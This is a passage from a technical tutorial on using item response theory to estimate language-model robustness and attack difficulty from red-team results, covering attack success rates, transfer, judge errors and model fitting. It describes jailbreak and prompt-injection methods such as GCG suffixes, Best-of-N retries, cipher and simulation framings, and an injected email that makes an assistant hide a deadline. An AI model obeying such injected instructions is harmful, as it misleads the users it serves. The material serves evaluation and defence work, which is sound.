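# Modelling attack difficulty and model robustness with item response theory

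## Attacks, transfer and latent traits

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for analysing tests. Given a record of who answered which question correctly, researchers can use IRT to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. Security researchers who study large language models have similar records, because they try many attacks on many models and note which attacks succeed against which models. They can apply IRT to these records to estimate how robust each model is and how hard each attack is to resist.

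### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a user-written input that gets the model to comply anyway. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the aim as disabling safeguards and extracting unsafe information.

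A prompt injection usually comes from someone other than the user. An outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read while it works, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Specialists call this an indirect injection, to distinguish it from one that the user types in. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

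Red-teamers are people who try such attacks to find weaknesses. A judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether each response counts as a success. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or attack goals that the judge counts as successful.

A measured attack success rate depends heavily on the counting rule. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, and they divided the successes by all attempts, including failed drafts. The rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, ran 630 fixed combinations of task and injected text on each of six models operating a web browser. They counted a success whenever the model clicked the planted button or link, and got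 rates from 13% to 43%. Because the two studies counted differently, the gap between their rates is not evidence about whose models were weaker. The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries. An attacker who makes 392 tries and needs only one success will get it about 98% of the time.

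Even with a fixed counting rule, ASR depends on both the model's robustness and the strength of the attacks it faced. When Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the ASR for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. IRT is designed to separate model robustness from attack strength.

### Transfer and its asymmetry

An attack transfers when it succeeds on both the source model, where the attacker developed it, and a different target model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that attacks can transfer even between models with different architectures or training data, so an attacker can develop an attack on an open model, whose files anyone can download, and then use it on a closed one. The transfer rate from source to target is the share of attacks successful on the source that also succeed on the target.

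Attacks found on robust models tend to work on weak ones. Attacks found on weak models often fail on robust ones.

Dziemian and colleagues found this transfer asymmetry across the models in their competition, and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar tendency among open models of different sizes. Korgul and colleagues found it among web agents. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that beat GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1. They also report that the attacks that broke their strongest model were roughly a subset of those that broke the weaker ones.

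To explain this, Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which most models share, whereas weak models fall to simpler tricks. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a shared weakness, may be that models can be ranked by robustness and attacks by how hard they are to resist, so an attack that beats a more robust model will usually beat less robust ones.

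In experiments by Angell and colleagues, transfer depended partly on how strong a jailbreak was against its source model, which is consistent with a single scale of robustness. But it also depended on how similarly the source and target models represent text internally. A single scale can't capture that similarity, because two models could have the same score and still be vulnerable to different attacks. A single scale might still explain most of the asymmetry, or robustness might have several dimensions that a single scale combines.

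### From a school test to a table of attacks

Suppose a class takes a test of thirty arithmetic questions. The teacher sees only which questions each pupil got right, but she can infer that some pupils are better at arithmetic than others because the same pupils tend to do well on question after question. Arithmetic skill is a latent trait, meaning a property that nobody observes directly but that we can infer from a pattern of responses. Counting correct answers works if everyone takes the same test. If half the class had an easier test, twenty out of thirty would mean different things for different pupils, and the teacher would need to know how hard each question was before she could compare them.

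Red-team results fit the same grid, which is called the response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab treats models as the test-takers, attacks as the questions ("items" in IRT), and resisting an attack as a correct answer. The latent trait is robustness, usually written θ (theta), and a model with a higher θ resists more attacks. Each attack has a difficulty, b, which is how hard it is to resist.

Applying methods from educational testing to AI models carries some risk. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, argue for measuring underlying traits in AI systems instead of scoring them task by task, but they warn that the signs of a trait in people may mean nothing in machines. For instance, quick responses are associated with high cognitive ability in humans, while small language models respond quickly because they are small. A model can also get a high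 θ by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, including legitimate questions, because it will then resist nearly every attack. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore wants any red-team test to include harmless prompts. Analysts may label θ "robustness", but it reflects whatever the attacks in the table have in common.

### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model takes its name from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For one model and one attack it reads

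P(resist) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model has θ = 1 and an attack has b = 0, then θ − b is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37. The model's chance of resisting is 1/1.37, or about 73%, so the attack has about a 27% chance of succeeding.

| θ − b | Chance of resisting | Chance that the attack succeeds |
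|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 88% |
| −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

An attack's difficulty, b, is the robustness θ at which it succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of θ multiplies a model's odds of resisting any given attack by e, or about 2.7. The predictions depend only on the difference between θ and b, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave the predictions unchanged. Richer item response models also let attacks vary in discrimination, meaning how sharply their chance of success falls as robustness rises.

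An even simpler rule, without probabilities, is that a model resists every attack with b at or below its θ and falls to all the others. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in their review *Item Response Theory*, trace this idea to Walker, who proposed in 1931 that anyone who can answer a harder question should be able to answer the easier ones on the same topic. Louis Guttman turned it into a formal model in the 1940s. Under Guttman's rule, the attacks that break a robust model would form an exact subset of those that break a weaker one. Korgul and colleagues found only an approximate subset. The same attack can also succeed once and fail later. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had come from, many failed. Sijtsma and Junker note that the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of Guttman's.

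An attack's difficulty, b, measures how hard it is for models to resist. A one-line attack that anybody could copy has a high b if robust models fall to it, and an elaborate one has a low b if nearly every model resists it. Writers on attacks also use "difficult" in other senses, from the attacker's side. *ContextualJailbreak* refers to "difficult targets", meaning models that are hard to break, and a "difficult attack" can mean one that took a specialist a week to write.

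The chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab uses both conventions. In its main formula θ is robustness, as above, but in a later passage θ is the model's vulnerability and β is the prompt's difficulty. The attack then succeeds with probability σ(θ − β), so a prompt with a high β rarely works. Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), changing the sign of both quantities converts one version into the other. An attack with b = 2 in the notation above has β = −2 in the reversed one, so a reader who misses the switch will mistake the strongest attacks for the weakest.

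### Local independence and unidimensionality

Applying the formula to a whole table requires further assumptions. One is local independence, which means that once θ is known, the outcome of one attack carries no information about the outcome of another. Outcomes may still be correlated across the table, since robust models resist many attacks and weak models resist few, but θ has to account for all of that correlation.

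Sijtsma and Junker explain that in schools the assumption fails when pupils learn during the test or have special knowledge that bears on some of the questions. A language model that starts each conversation afresh does not learn from one attack to the next, but special knowledge is still a concern. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attack texts, all from one participant, that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. If a developer has trained a model to distrust that framing, most of the 63 will probably fail together, whatever the model's general robustness, so they would be more like one repeated question than 63 separate ones.

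Unidimensionality means that a single latent trait is enough to account for the associations in the table. It would fail, for example, if resisting role-play jailbreaks and resisting instructions hidden in web pages were separate skills. If an analyst gave each model only one overall θ, then among models with the same θ, those that resisted one role-play attack would still be more likely to resist the next. Using a trait for each skill would remove that remaining association. Sijtsma and Junker describe the search for the number of dimensions as adding traits until local independence holds as nearly as possible. They say this is simple in principle and far from trivial in practice, and they regard one-dimensional models as idealisations for a first attempt at the data.

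Most IRT models also assume monotonicity, which here means that a higher θ never lowers the chance of resisting an attack. An attack written in cipher could violate this assumption if only the more capable models can read the cipher and those models are also the more robust ones.

### Origins and first uses in machine learning

IRT grew out of educational testing in the mid-twentieth century, along two separate lines. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, follow the American line through Ledyard Tucker and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In 1946 Tucker gave a mathematical form to the curve linking ability to the chance of a correct answer, and in 1950 Lazarsfeld treated responses as the product of an unobserved trait. Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service, brought these ideas together in a 1952 monograph. Lord used the normal distribution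 for the curve, and in the late 1950s Allan Birnbaum replaced it with the more convenient logistic function.

Rasch worked almost alone in Denmark, starting from data for a military exam in 1952, and published his own account in 1960. Clauser and colleagues note that he never wrote the formula that now bears his name. He gave the chance of a correct answer as ξ / (ξ + δ), where ξ is the person's proficiency and δ is the item's difficulty, both positive numbers. Setting ξ = e^θ and δ = e^b gives the modern form. In the worked case above, ξ is 2.718 and δ is 1, so the chance is 2.718 / 3.718, which is again 0.73.

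Followers of Lord and of Rasch argued for decades over whether a model should fit the data or the data should fit the model. One-parameter models like Rasch's are now the most popular among testing organisations, mainly because they are easy to use and work with modest samples. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) report in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* that IRT is used to build, evaluate or score the SAT, the GRE and TOEFL.

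That paper brought IRT to natural language processing. The items were 180 sentence pairs, and the task was to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Lalor and colleagues had about 1,000 online workers label each half of the set, fitted the model to the human answers, and then scored software on the resulting scale. High accuracy did not always mean a high IRT score, because the score also depended on which items a system got right.

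In the same year, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, by Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, replaced human test-takers with 128 classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. The test items were the individual examples in a dataset. An earlier trial had used only one type of classifier, but this one used 15 families and added artificial extremes, such as a classifier that is always right and one that guesses at random. *Item response theory in AI*, a 2019 journal article by Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, developed the approach into a way of comparing classifiers across levels of difficulty.

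Red-team studies have to use models as the test-takers, as the classifier studies did, since nobody can calibrate a jailbreak on a thousand people. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had only 13 models, and the study by Korgul and colleagues had six. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), who applied IRT to game-playing programs in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, stress that all such estimates depend on the systems and problems used. A θ of 1 estimated from 13 models therefore shows a model's position among those 13, under the attacks tried.

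## Collecting a table of attacks and models

Before fitting an item response model, a red team has to decide what each row of its response matrix represents, which cells to fill, how many times to repeat each attack, and who will judge the responses. Statistical methods can correct only some bad choices later.

### What one row stands for

Jailbreak studies usually start from a list of harmful requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each request as the attacker's goal. A jailbreaking method rewrites the request, for example by encoding it or adding a misleading suffix. A row of the table could therefore be a goal, a method, or a prompt that applies one method to one goal.

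The finished prompt is usually the best choice of row for IRT, because every model then faces the same item. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the 315 harmful requests in the MultiJail dataset, each in ten languages, giving 3,150 rows. Coarser rows lose information. If each row is a method, a method that always works for fraud and never for weapons looks the same as one that works half the time for both. If each row is a goal, studies often count a success when any attempt achieves it, so trying more methods makes every model look weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading name because the published figures generally give the share of goals achieved.

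Some attack methods generate new text for each target model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts it over hundreds of steps until a particular model is likely to start its answer by agreeing. GCG produces different strings when run separately against two models, so "GCG on request 17" is not a single item, and its success rate partly measures how well the method adapts to each model. To get a fixed item and study transfer, the red team has to develop the string on one model and send the same string to all the others.

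The prompts in the rows also need checking, because some may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a widely cited jailbreak study. They found that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another prompt in the same set asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Nearly every model will answer that prompt, so an IRT model would give it a very high b, as if it were a very strong attack.

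The number of rows limits precision. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that most jailbreak datasets have between 100 and 500 prompts. If 75 out of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, too wide to separate many pairs of models.

Each column should also be defined as a model with its settings fixed, because small changes in settings can change the ASR a lot. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying the set-up in small ways that any careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) and fell to 47% without one. But adding columns by varying the settings doesn't add many test-takers. Zhang and colleagues' table had 61 configurations of 16 models,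 most of which differed only in how randomly the model chose its words. Two configurations of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for configurations of different models with similar success rates, so for estimating how attacks behave across models, the table is closer to 16 columns than to 61.

### Crossed designs and competition logs

In a crossed design, researchers run every attack on every model. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt to each configuration ten times and collected about 1.9 million responses, of which only 0.7% were invalid or missing. When a table is this complete, a simple average is enough to rank the models fairly.

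Competition logs leave many more gaps in the table because participants choose which model to attack, reword their prompts between tries and often move on once they succeed. Suppose participants try only weak attacks, with b = −1, on a model with θ = 1. Under the Rasch model, it resists 88% of them. Experts attack a more robust model, with θ = 2, using attacks with b = 2. That model resists only 50% of them, so its ASR is about four times as high even though it is safer.

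IRT can correct for this if enough attacks link the models. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six types of attack, with a third of the pairings missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, and the best product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by their averages gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while an IRT model recovered the true order exactly. Kang generated the data from the same kind of model used to analyse it, so the simulation shows what IRT can do when its assumptions hold. The result also depended on overlap, with every product facing at least two types of attack and every type tried on at least three products. Many prompts in a competition log go to only one model, so they provide no information about how the models compare. Organisers can create the overlap by rerunning the prompts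 on every model, as Dziemian and colleagues did with successful attacks from their competition. The analyst should then use only the reruns, because the original attempts were selected for having succeeded.

Stopping after a success also distorts the ASR. Suppose a participant has two prompts for one model, one that works on 50% of tries and one that works on 2%, and repeats each until it succeeds. On average the first takes 2 tries and the second takes 50, so the log has 2 successes in about 52 attempts, an ASR of about 4%. The average chance of success on a single try is 26%. If the log records only whether each prompt eventually worked, the ASR is 100%.

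Whether IRT can handle empty cells depends on why they are empty. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions* gives the standard classification. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the responses, missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded responses, and missing not at random if they depend on unrecorded ones. Standard ways of fitting IRT models can ignore the gaps in the first two cases. For instance, they can ignore the gaps left by stopping after a success if the log includes every failed try and the prompt stays the same, because the recorded results fully explain why the tries ended.

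*A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn) distinguishes internal selection, which depends on earlier results in the same test, from external selection, which depends on outside information. For example, a red-teamer selects internally by moving on to stronger attacks after weak ones fail, and externally by picking a model because of its reputation. In both cases the analyst has to include the information behind the choice when estimating the attacks' difficulties, so that information must be recorded.

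The hardest case is when participants can tell which attacks will work. Suppose 20 out of 100 attacks would succeed against each of two equally robust models. Participants try all 100 on model A and get an ASR of 20%. They know model B well, so they try only 40 attacks on it, including 16 of the 20 that would succeed, and get an ASR of 40%. IRT would correct for this if those 40 were simply the strongest attacks against models in general. But if participants chose them because they knew about weaknesses specific to B, IRT would make B look less robust than it is.

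Psychometricians have studied similar problems with pupils who skip questions. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, considered omitted answers and tests that let examinees choose their questions. In the model named after them, as *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* presents it, the chance that a response is observed depends on the response itself:

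P(observed) = σ(ξ − β − δX).

For attacks, X is 1 if the model would resist and 0 otherwise, ξ is how readily people attack that model, and β is how rarely they use that attack. If attackers avoid attacks that would fail, δ is positive. Another approach, which *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* attributes to Holman and Glas, treats the tendency to leave items out as a second latent variable. Both approaches rely on assumptions that we can't fully check from the log because nobody saw the missing outcomes, a problem that a crossed design avoids.

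### Repeated tries

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If it works on a share p of tries, and the tries are independent, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Success on one try (p) | At least once in 10 | At least once in 50 | At least once in 392 |
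|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses for each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG drew only one. They also took harmful requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, with no jailbreak added, 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model at a very random sampling setting. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had a reported ASR of 88%, though with a different judge.

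The any-success rule can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model X has a 20% chance of complying with each prompt on each try, while model Y always complies with a fifth of the prompts and never with the rest. Both have an ASR of 20% on one try. After 50 tries, X has complied with practically every prompt, while Y's ASR is still 20%. The rate after 50 tries is worth knowing because an attacker who can keep retrying will do better against X, but it measures something different from the rate on one try.

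The rule for scoring repeated tries shifts the estimated difficulties. Under the Rasch model, the chance of resisting ten independent tries is σ(θ − b)^10, which equals one half when θ is about 2.6 above b. An attack with b = 0 on one try would therefore have a difficulty of about 2.6 if success on any of ten tries counted as a success. If one laboratory records single tries and another records any success in ten, an analyst who merges their tables will underestimate the robustness of the second laboratory's models. Recording the number of successes and tries in each cell avoids this problem, because analysts can estimate either rate from those counts.

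Repeated sampling also helps show whether one trait underlies the table. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses from models that differed on a single trait, then ran a principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of columns that accounts for the most variation. That component accounted for only 24% of the variance with one sample per cell, 73% with ten samples averaged in each cell, and more than 85% with thirty. They chose ten for their study to balance accuracy against the amount of sampling required.

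The simulation had only one dimension of robustness, although the 24% alone might suggest many. Most of the remaining variation was chance. The exact percentages depend on how Zhang and colleagues set up the simulation, and this problem affects IRT less because IRT allows for chance variation in individual outcomes. Running one prompt ten times gives a more precise estimate of how a model responds to that wording, including any quirk in how it handles it, but adds much less information about the model's general robustness than running ten different prompts would.

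### Errors by the judge

Everything so far assumes that the table records real successes. Judges make mistakes, and the effect on ASR is easy to derive. Let α be the true attack success rate. (Some IRT papers use the same letter for discrimination.) The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. A share α of attempts succeed, and the judge counts TPR of those. The other 1 − α fail, and the judge counts FPR of those. Adding the two gives

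measured ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally robust systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems. The rates below follow from their figures.

| | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
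| System B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. If every attack had b = 0, a Rasch model fitted to these rates would put A at θ = 0.16 and B at −0.41, although the true value for both is 0. Collecting more attacks would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them.

Judges disagree in ways that affect model rankings. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

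False positives matter most for robust models, because nearly all attacks on them fail. With a true ASR of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured ASR is 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false. Repeated tries make this worse. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this happening with Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, human labellers rated only 22% harmful. On a balanced subset, four other automated judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy also varied with the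 model under attack. For plain harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

The study behind those figures left out everything that the first judge had passed as safe, including many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the figures don't mean that half of all verdicts in a red-team table are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had two people check 300 responses across ten languages, one agreed with the automated judge on 93% of them and the other on 97%. Even so, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised the measured success rate from 6.6% to 9.7% for one GPT-4o-mini configuration, but only from 2.8% to 3.6% for a DeepSeek one.

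If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works only if TPR is greater than FPR. For system B above it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which is the correct 50%. Estimating the error rates requires labelling a sample of responses by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval around the corrected estimate.

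Error rates estimated from one model's responses may not hold for another's. With system A's rates, B's corrected ASR would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case on exam-style questions in which sharing error rates between two models reversed the sign of the difference in their accuracy. Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, separately for each model. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a difference in J between models suggests that they should not share error rates. Equal values don't guarantee that sharing is safe, though, since J is 0.6 for both A and B. It is safer to compare TPR and FPR separately across models and, where the labels allow, across attacks.

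### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. This requires stating the definition of success, the population of goals and the conditions for the attacker. Comparing an any-of-392 rate with a single-try rate fails this condition, as would a medical trial that compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

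The second is measurement validity, which requires the measured ASRs to accurately reflect those quantities. It fails if a set of "harmful" prompts includes harmless ones, or if the judge makes different errors on different models. Using the same procedure for every system is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and it is not always necessary. For example, a fair test of one system in English and French would need different prompts but the same definition of harm.

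IRT relaxes these requirements by allowing comparisons between models that faced different attacks, provided the attacks overlap. It doesn't correct for a biased judge or for cells that follow different counting rules, and it doesn't settle comparisons between types of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a dataset may contain the equivalent of a beginner's test on one topic and a graduate's test on another. If weapons prompts have higher b values than fraud prompts, they may be better written, or developers may have trained their models less thoroughly on weapons.

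### Resisting an attack and failing to carry it out

An attack can also fail because the model is incompetent. It may not understand a request in Javanese or in cipher, or it may try to write malicious code and produce something that doesn't run. Counting these failures as resistance makes θ a mixture of caution and incompetence, so a model could appear to lose robustness when it merely becomes more capable.

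Judges differ on whether to count a response as harmful when its instructions would not work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored willingness to comply, so they counted such responses as harmful. This rule is sensible for measuring resistance. To estimate the damage an attacker could do, the judge would have to check whether the output works, and θ would then have a different meaning.

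Zhang and colleagues checked for failures of understanding in the Grok models, which gave more unsafe answers in English than in less widely used languages. Only 2.2% of responses showed a misunderstanding, and correcting for them changed the success rates by at most about one percentage point. But the prompts were ordinary requests in ordinary languages, and the share could be much larger for ciphers or multi-step agent tasks. A red team can test whether each model understands the format by giving it a harmless task in that format. If a model can't decode a harmless message in a cipher, its failure to follow a harmful one is weak evidence about its safety training. Recording refusal, misunderstanding, failed attempt and success as separate outcomes lets later analysts decide how to group them.

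### Public item-level data

Few red-team studies publish results for each attack-model pair, and an IRT model can't be fitted to an overall ASR. Among the public tables described here, the data from Zhang and colleagues are the best starting point because they are crossed, include ten runs per pair and come with code. They are limited as a test of attacks in general because the prompts are translated harmful requests with no elaborate jailbreaks, and all the models come from five commercial families.

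Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* page has a response matrix of 2,001 items and ten test-takers, covering five jailbreak methods. It keeps each judge's decisions separate, so an analyst can refit the model under each judge and check whether the estimates change. Ten test-takers is a small number for estimating the properties of 2,001 items, and the lab marks the benchmark as saturated, so it may no longer separate current models well.

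The labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety* are also public. They cover four models and are useful for studying judges. They include only responses that one judge had flagged, so they can show how often that judge's positive verdicts were right, but not how many successes it missed.

A much larger collection exists for ordinary benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, which has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Its format would also suit red-team data, since each record keeps the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the scores. The paper argues that such records should be published because faulty items, and tests that measure the wrong thing, are nearly impossible to detect from overall scores. Red-team research needs such records too.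 Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

Publishing working attacks is risky, but fitting an IRT model requires only an ID for each attack and model, the settings, and the outcome of every try. A developer could release this data and keep the prompts private, though outsiders then couldn't check whether the prompts were harmful or the judge's verdicts were correct.

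## Choosing and fitting a one-dimensional model

The Rasch model assumes that all attacks separate robust models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that assumption and gives each attack its own discrimination, a:

P(resist) = σ(a(θ − b)).

We can try three attacks, all with b = 1, on a weak model at θ = 0 and a robust one at θ = 2.

| Discrimination (a) | Success against θ = 0 | Success against θ = 2 |
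|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 (as in Rasch) | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |

The attack with a = 2 is the best of the three against the weak model and the worst against the robust one. Attacks therefore have no single order of strength under the 2PL, unlike under the Rasch model, where an attack with a higher b is more likely to succeed against every model.

An attack may have a low discrimination *a* because its success depends on something other than general robustness, such as whether a developer trained against one format. A negative *a* would mean that the attack works better on robust models, as an attack written in cipher might. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, removed test items on which weaker models scored higher than stronger ones. Other analysts rule out negative values, so the fit gives such an attack an *a* close to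 zero. A red team should look at these attacks before dropping them, since one that works mainly on robust models may be the most worrying in the table.

The 2PL also gives up a convenient property of the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab treats as one reason for its special status. Write x = 1 when a model resists an attack and x = 0 when it doesn't. Under Rasch, the logarithm of the probability of a model's whole row of results is

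θ·Σx − Σxb − Σ log(1 + e^(θ−b)).

Only the first term contains both θ and the results, and the only result it uses is the number of attacks the model resisted, so the estimate of θ doesn't depend on which ones they were. Under the 2PL, the first term becomes θ·Σax, so resisting an attack with a = 2 counts four times as much as resisting one with a = 0.5.

### Floors, ceilings and grades

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, below which the chance of resisting can't fall:

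P(resist) = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that the floor was meant for multiple-choice questions, where people who don't know the answer can still guess it. The four-parameter model (4PL) adds a ceiling, d, replacing 1 − c with d − c.

Models don't guess their way into refusing, but an unreliable judge produces the same floor and ceiling. Putting the 2PL into the formula for judge errors gives

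P(judge records resistance) = (1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR)·σ(a(θ − b)),

which is a 4PL with c = 1 − TPR and d = 1 − FPR. If the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, a model that always gives in will appear to resist 10% of attacks, and a perfectly robust one will appear to resist only 70%. A red team that has measured its judge's error rates on hand-labelled responses can put those values into the formula and avoid estimating c and d from the table.

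The extra parameters of the 3PL and 4PL are hard to estimate from the table. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 language models as test-takers. The 3PL improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters on only one benchmark, HarmBench, possibly because the judge was lenient on some prompts. The 4PL's extra parameters were not justified on any benchmark. On several, the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL. Since the 3PL is a special case of the 4PL, this means the software had failed to find the best 4PL fit.

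Judges often grade responses on several levels, such as full refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The graded response model gives each attack one discrimination and one threshold for each step between levels, as *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) describes. Suppose an attack has discrimination a = 1, a threshold of −1 for resisting at least partly, and a threshold of 1 for refusing fully. A model at θ = 0 resists at least partly with probability σ(1) = 73% and refuses fully with probability σ(−1) = 27%. It therefore complies fully 27% of the time and partly 46%.

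In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. They reduced graded verdicts to two levels, counting a response as safe only if the judge put it in the top safety category. They acknowledge that this discards information about severity. The graded model keeps this information but needs one more parameter per attack for each extra level.

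### Fixing the origin and the unit

In the 2PL, both the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The predicted probabilities stay the same if we subtract any number m from every θ and b, divide the results by a positive number s, and multiply every a by s. For example, with m = 1 and s = 2, models at θ = 0 and θ = 2 move to −0.5 and 0.5, and an attack with b = 1 and a = 0.5 becomes one with b = 0 and a = 1. The attack still succeeds 62% of the time against the first model and 38% against the second.

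Analysts therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Most set the mean of θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, though they can also fix the average attack difficulty. The Rasch model sets every a to 1, which fixes the unit, so analysts only have to choose the origin.

The convention matters when comparing studies. If the mean θ is set to 0, adding several weak models to the table raises the θ of every other model, even though those models haven't changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) treats this dependence on the chosen population as a drawback of IRT. Two tables share a scale only if they have models or attacks in common to link them. Some papers also multiply a by a constant, 1.702, in the formula, so an a of 1 in those papers is 1.702 in the notation used here.

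### Joint and marginal maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the parameter values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The joint version treats every θ, a and b as an unknown. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Choose starting values from the raw success rates.
2. Hold the attacks' parameters fixed and find the best θ for each model.
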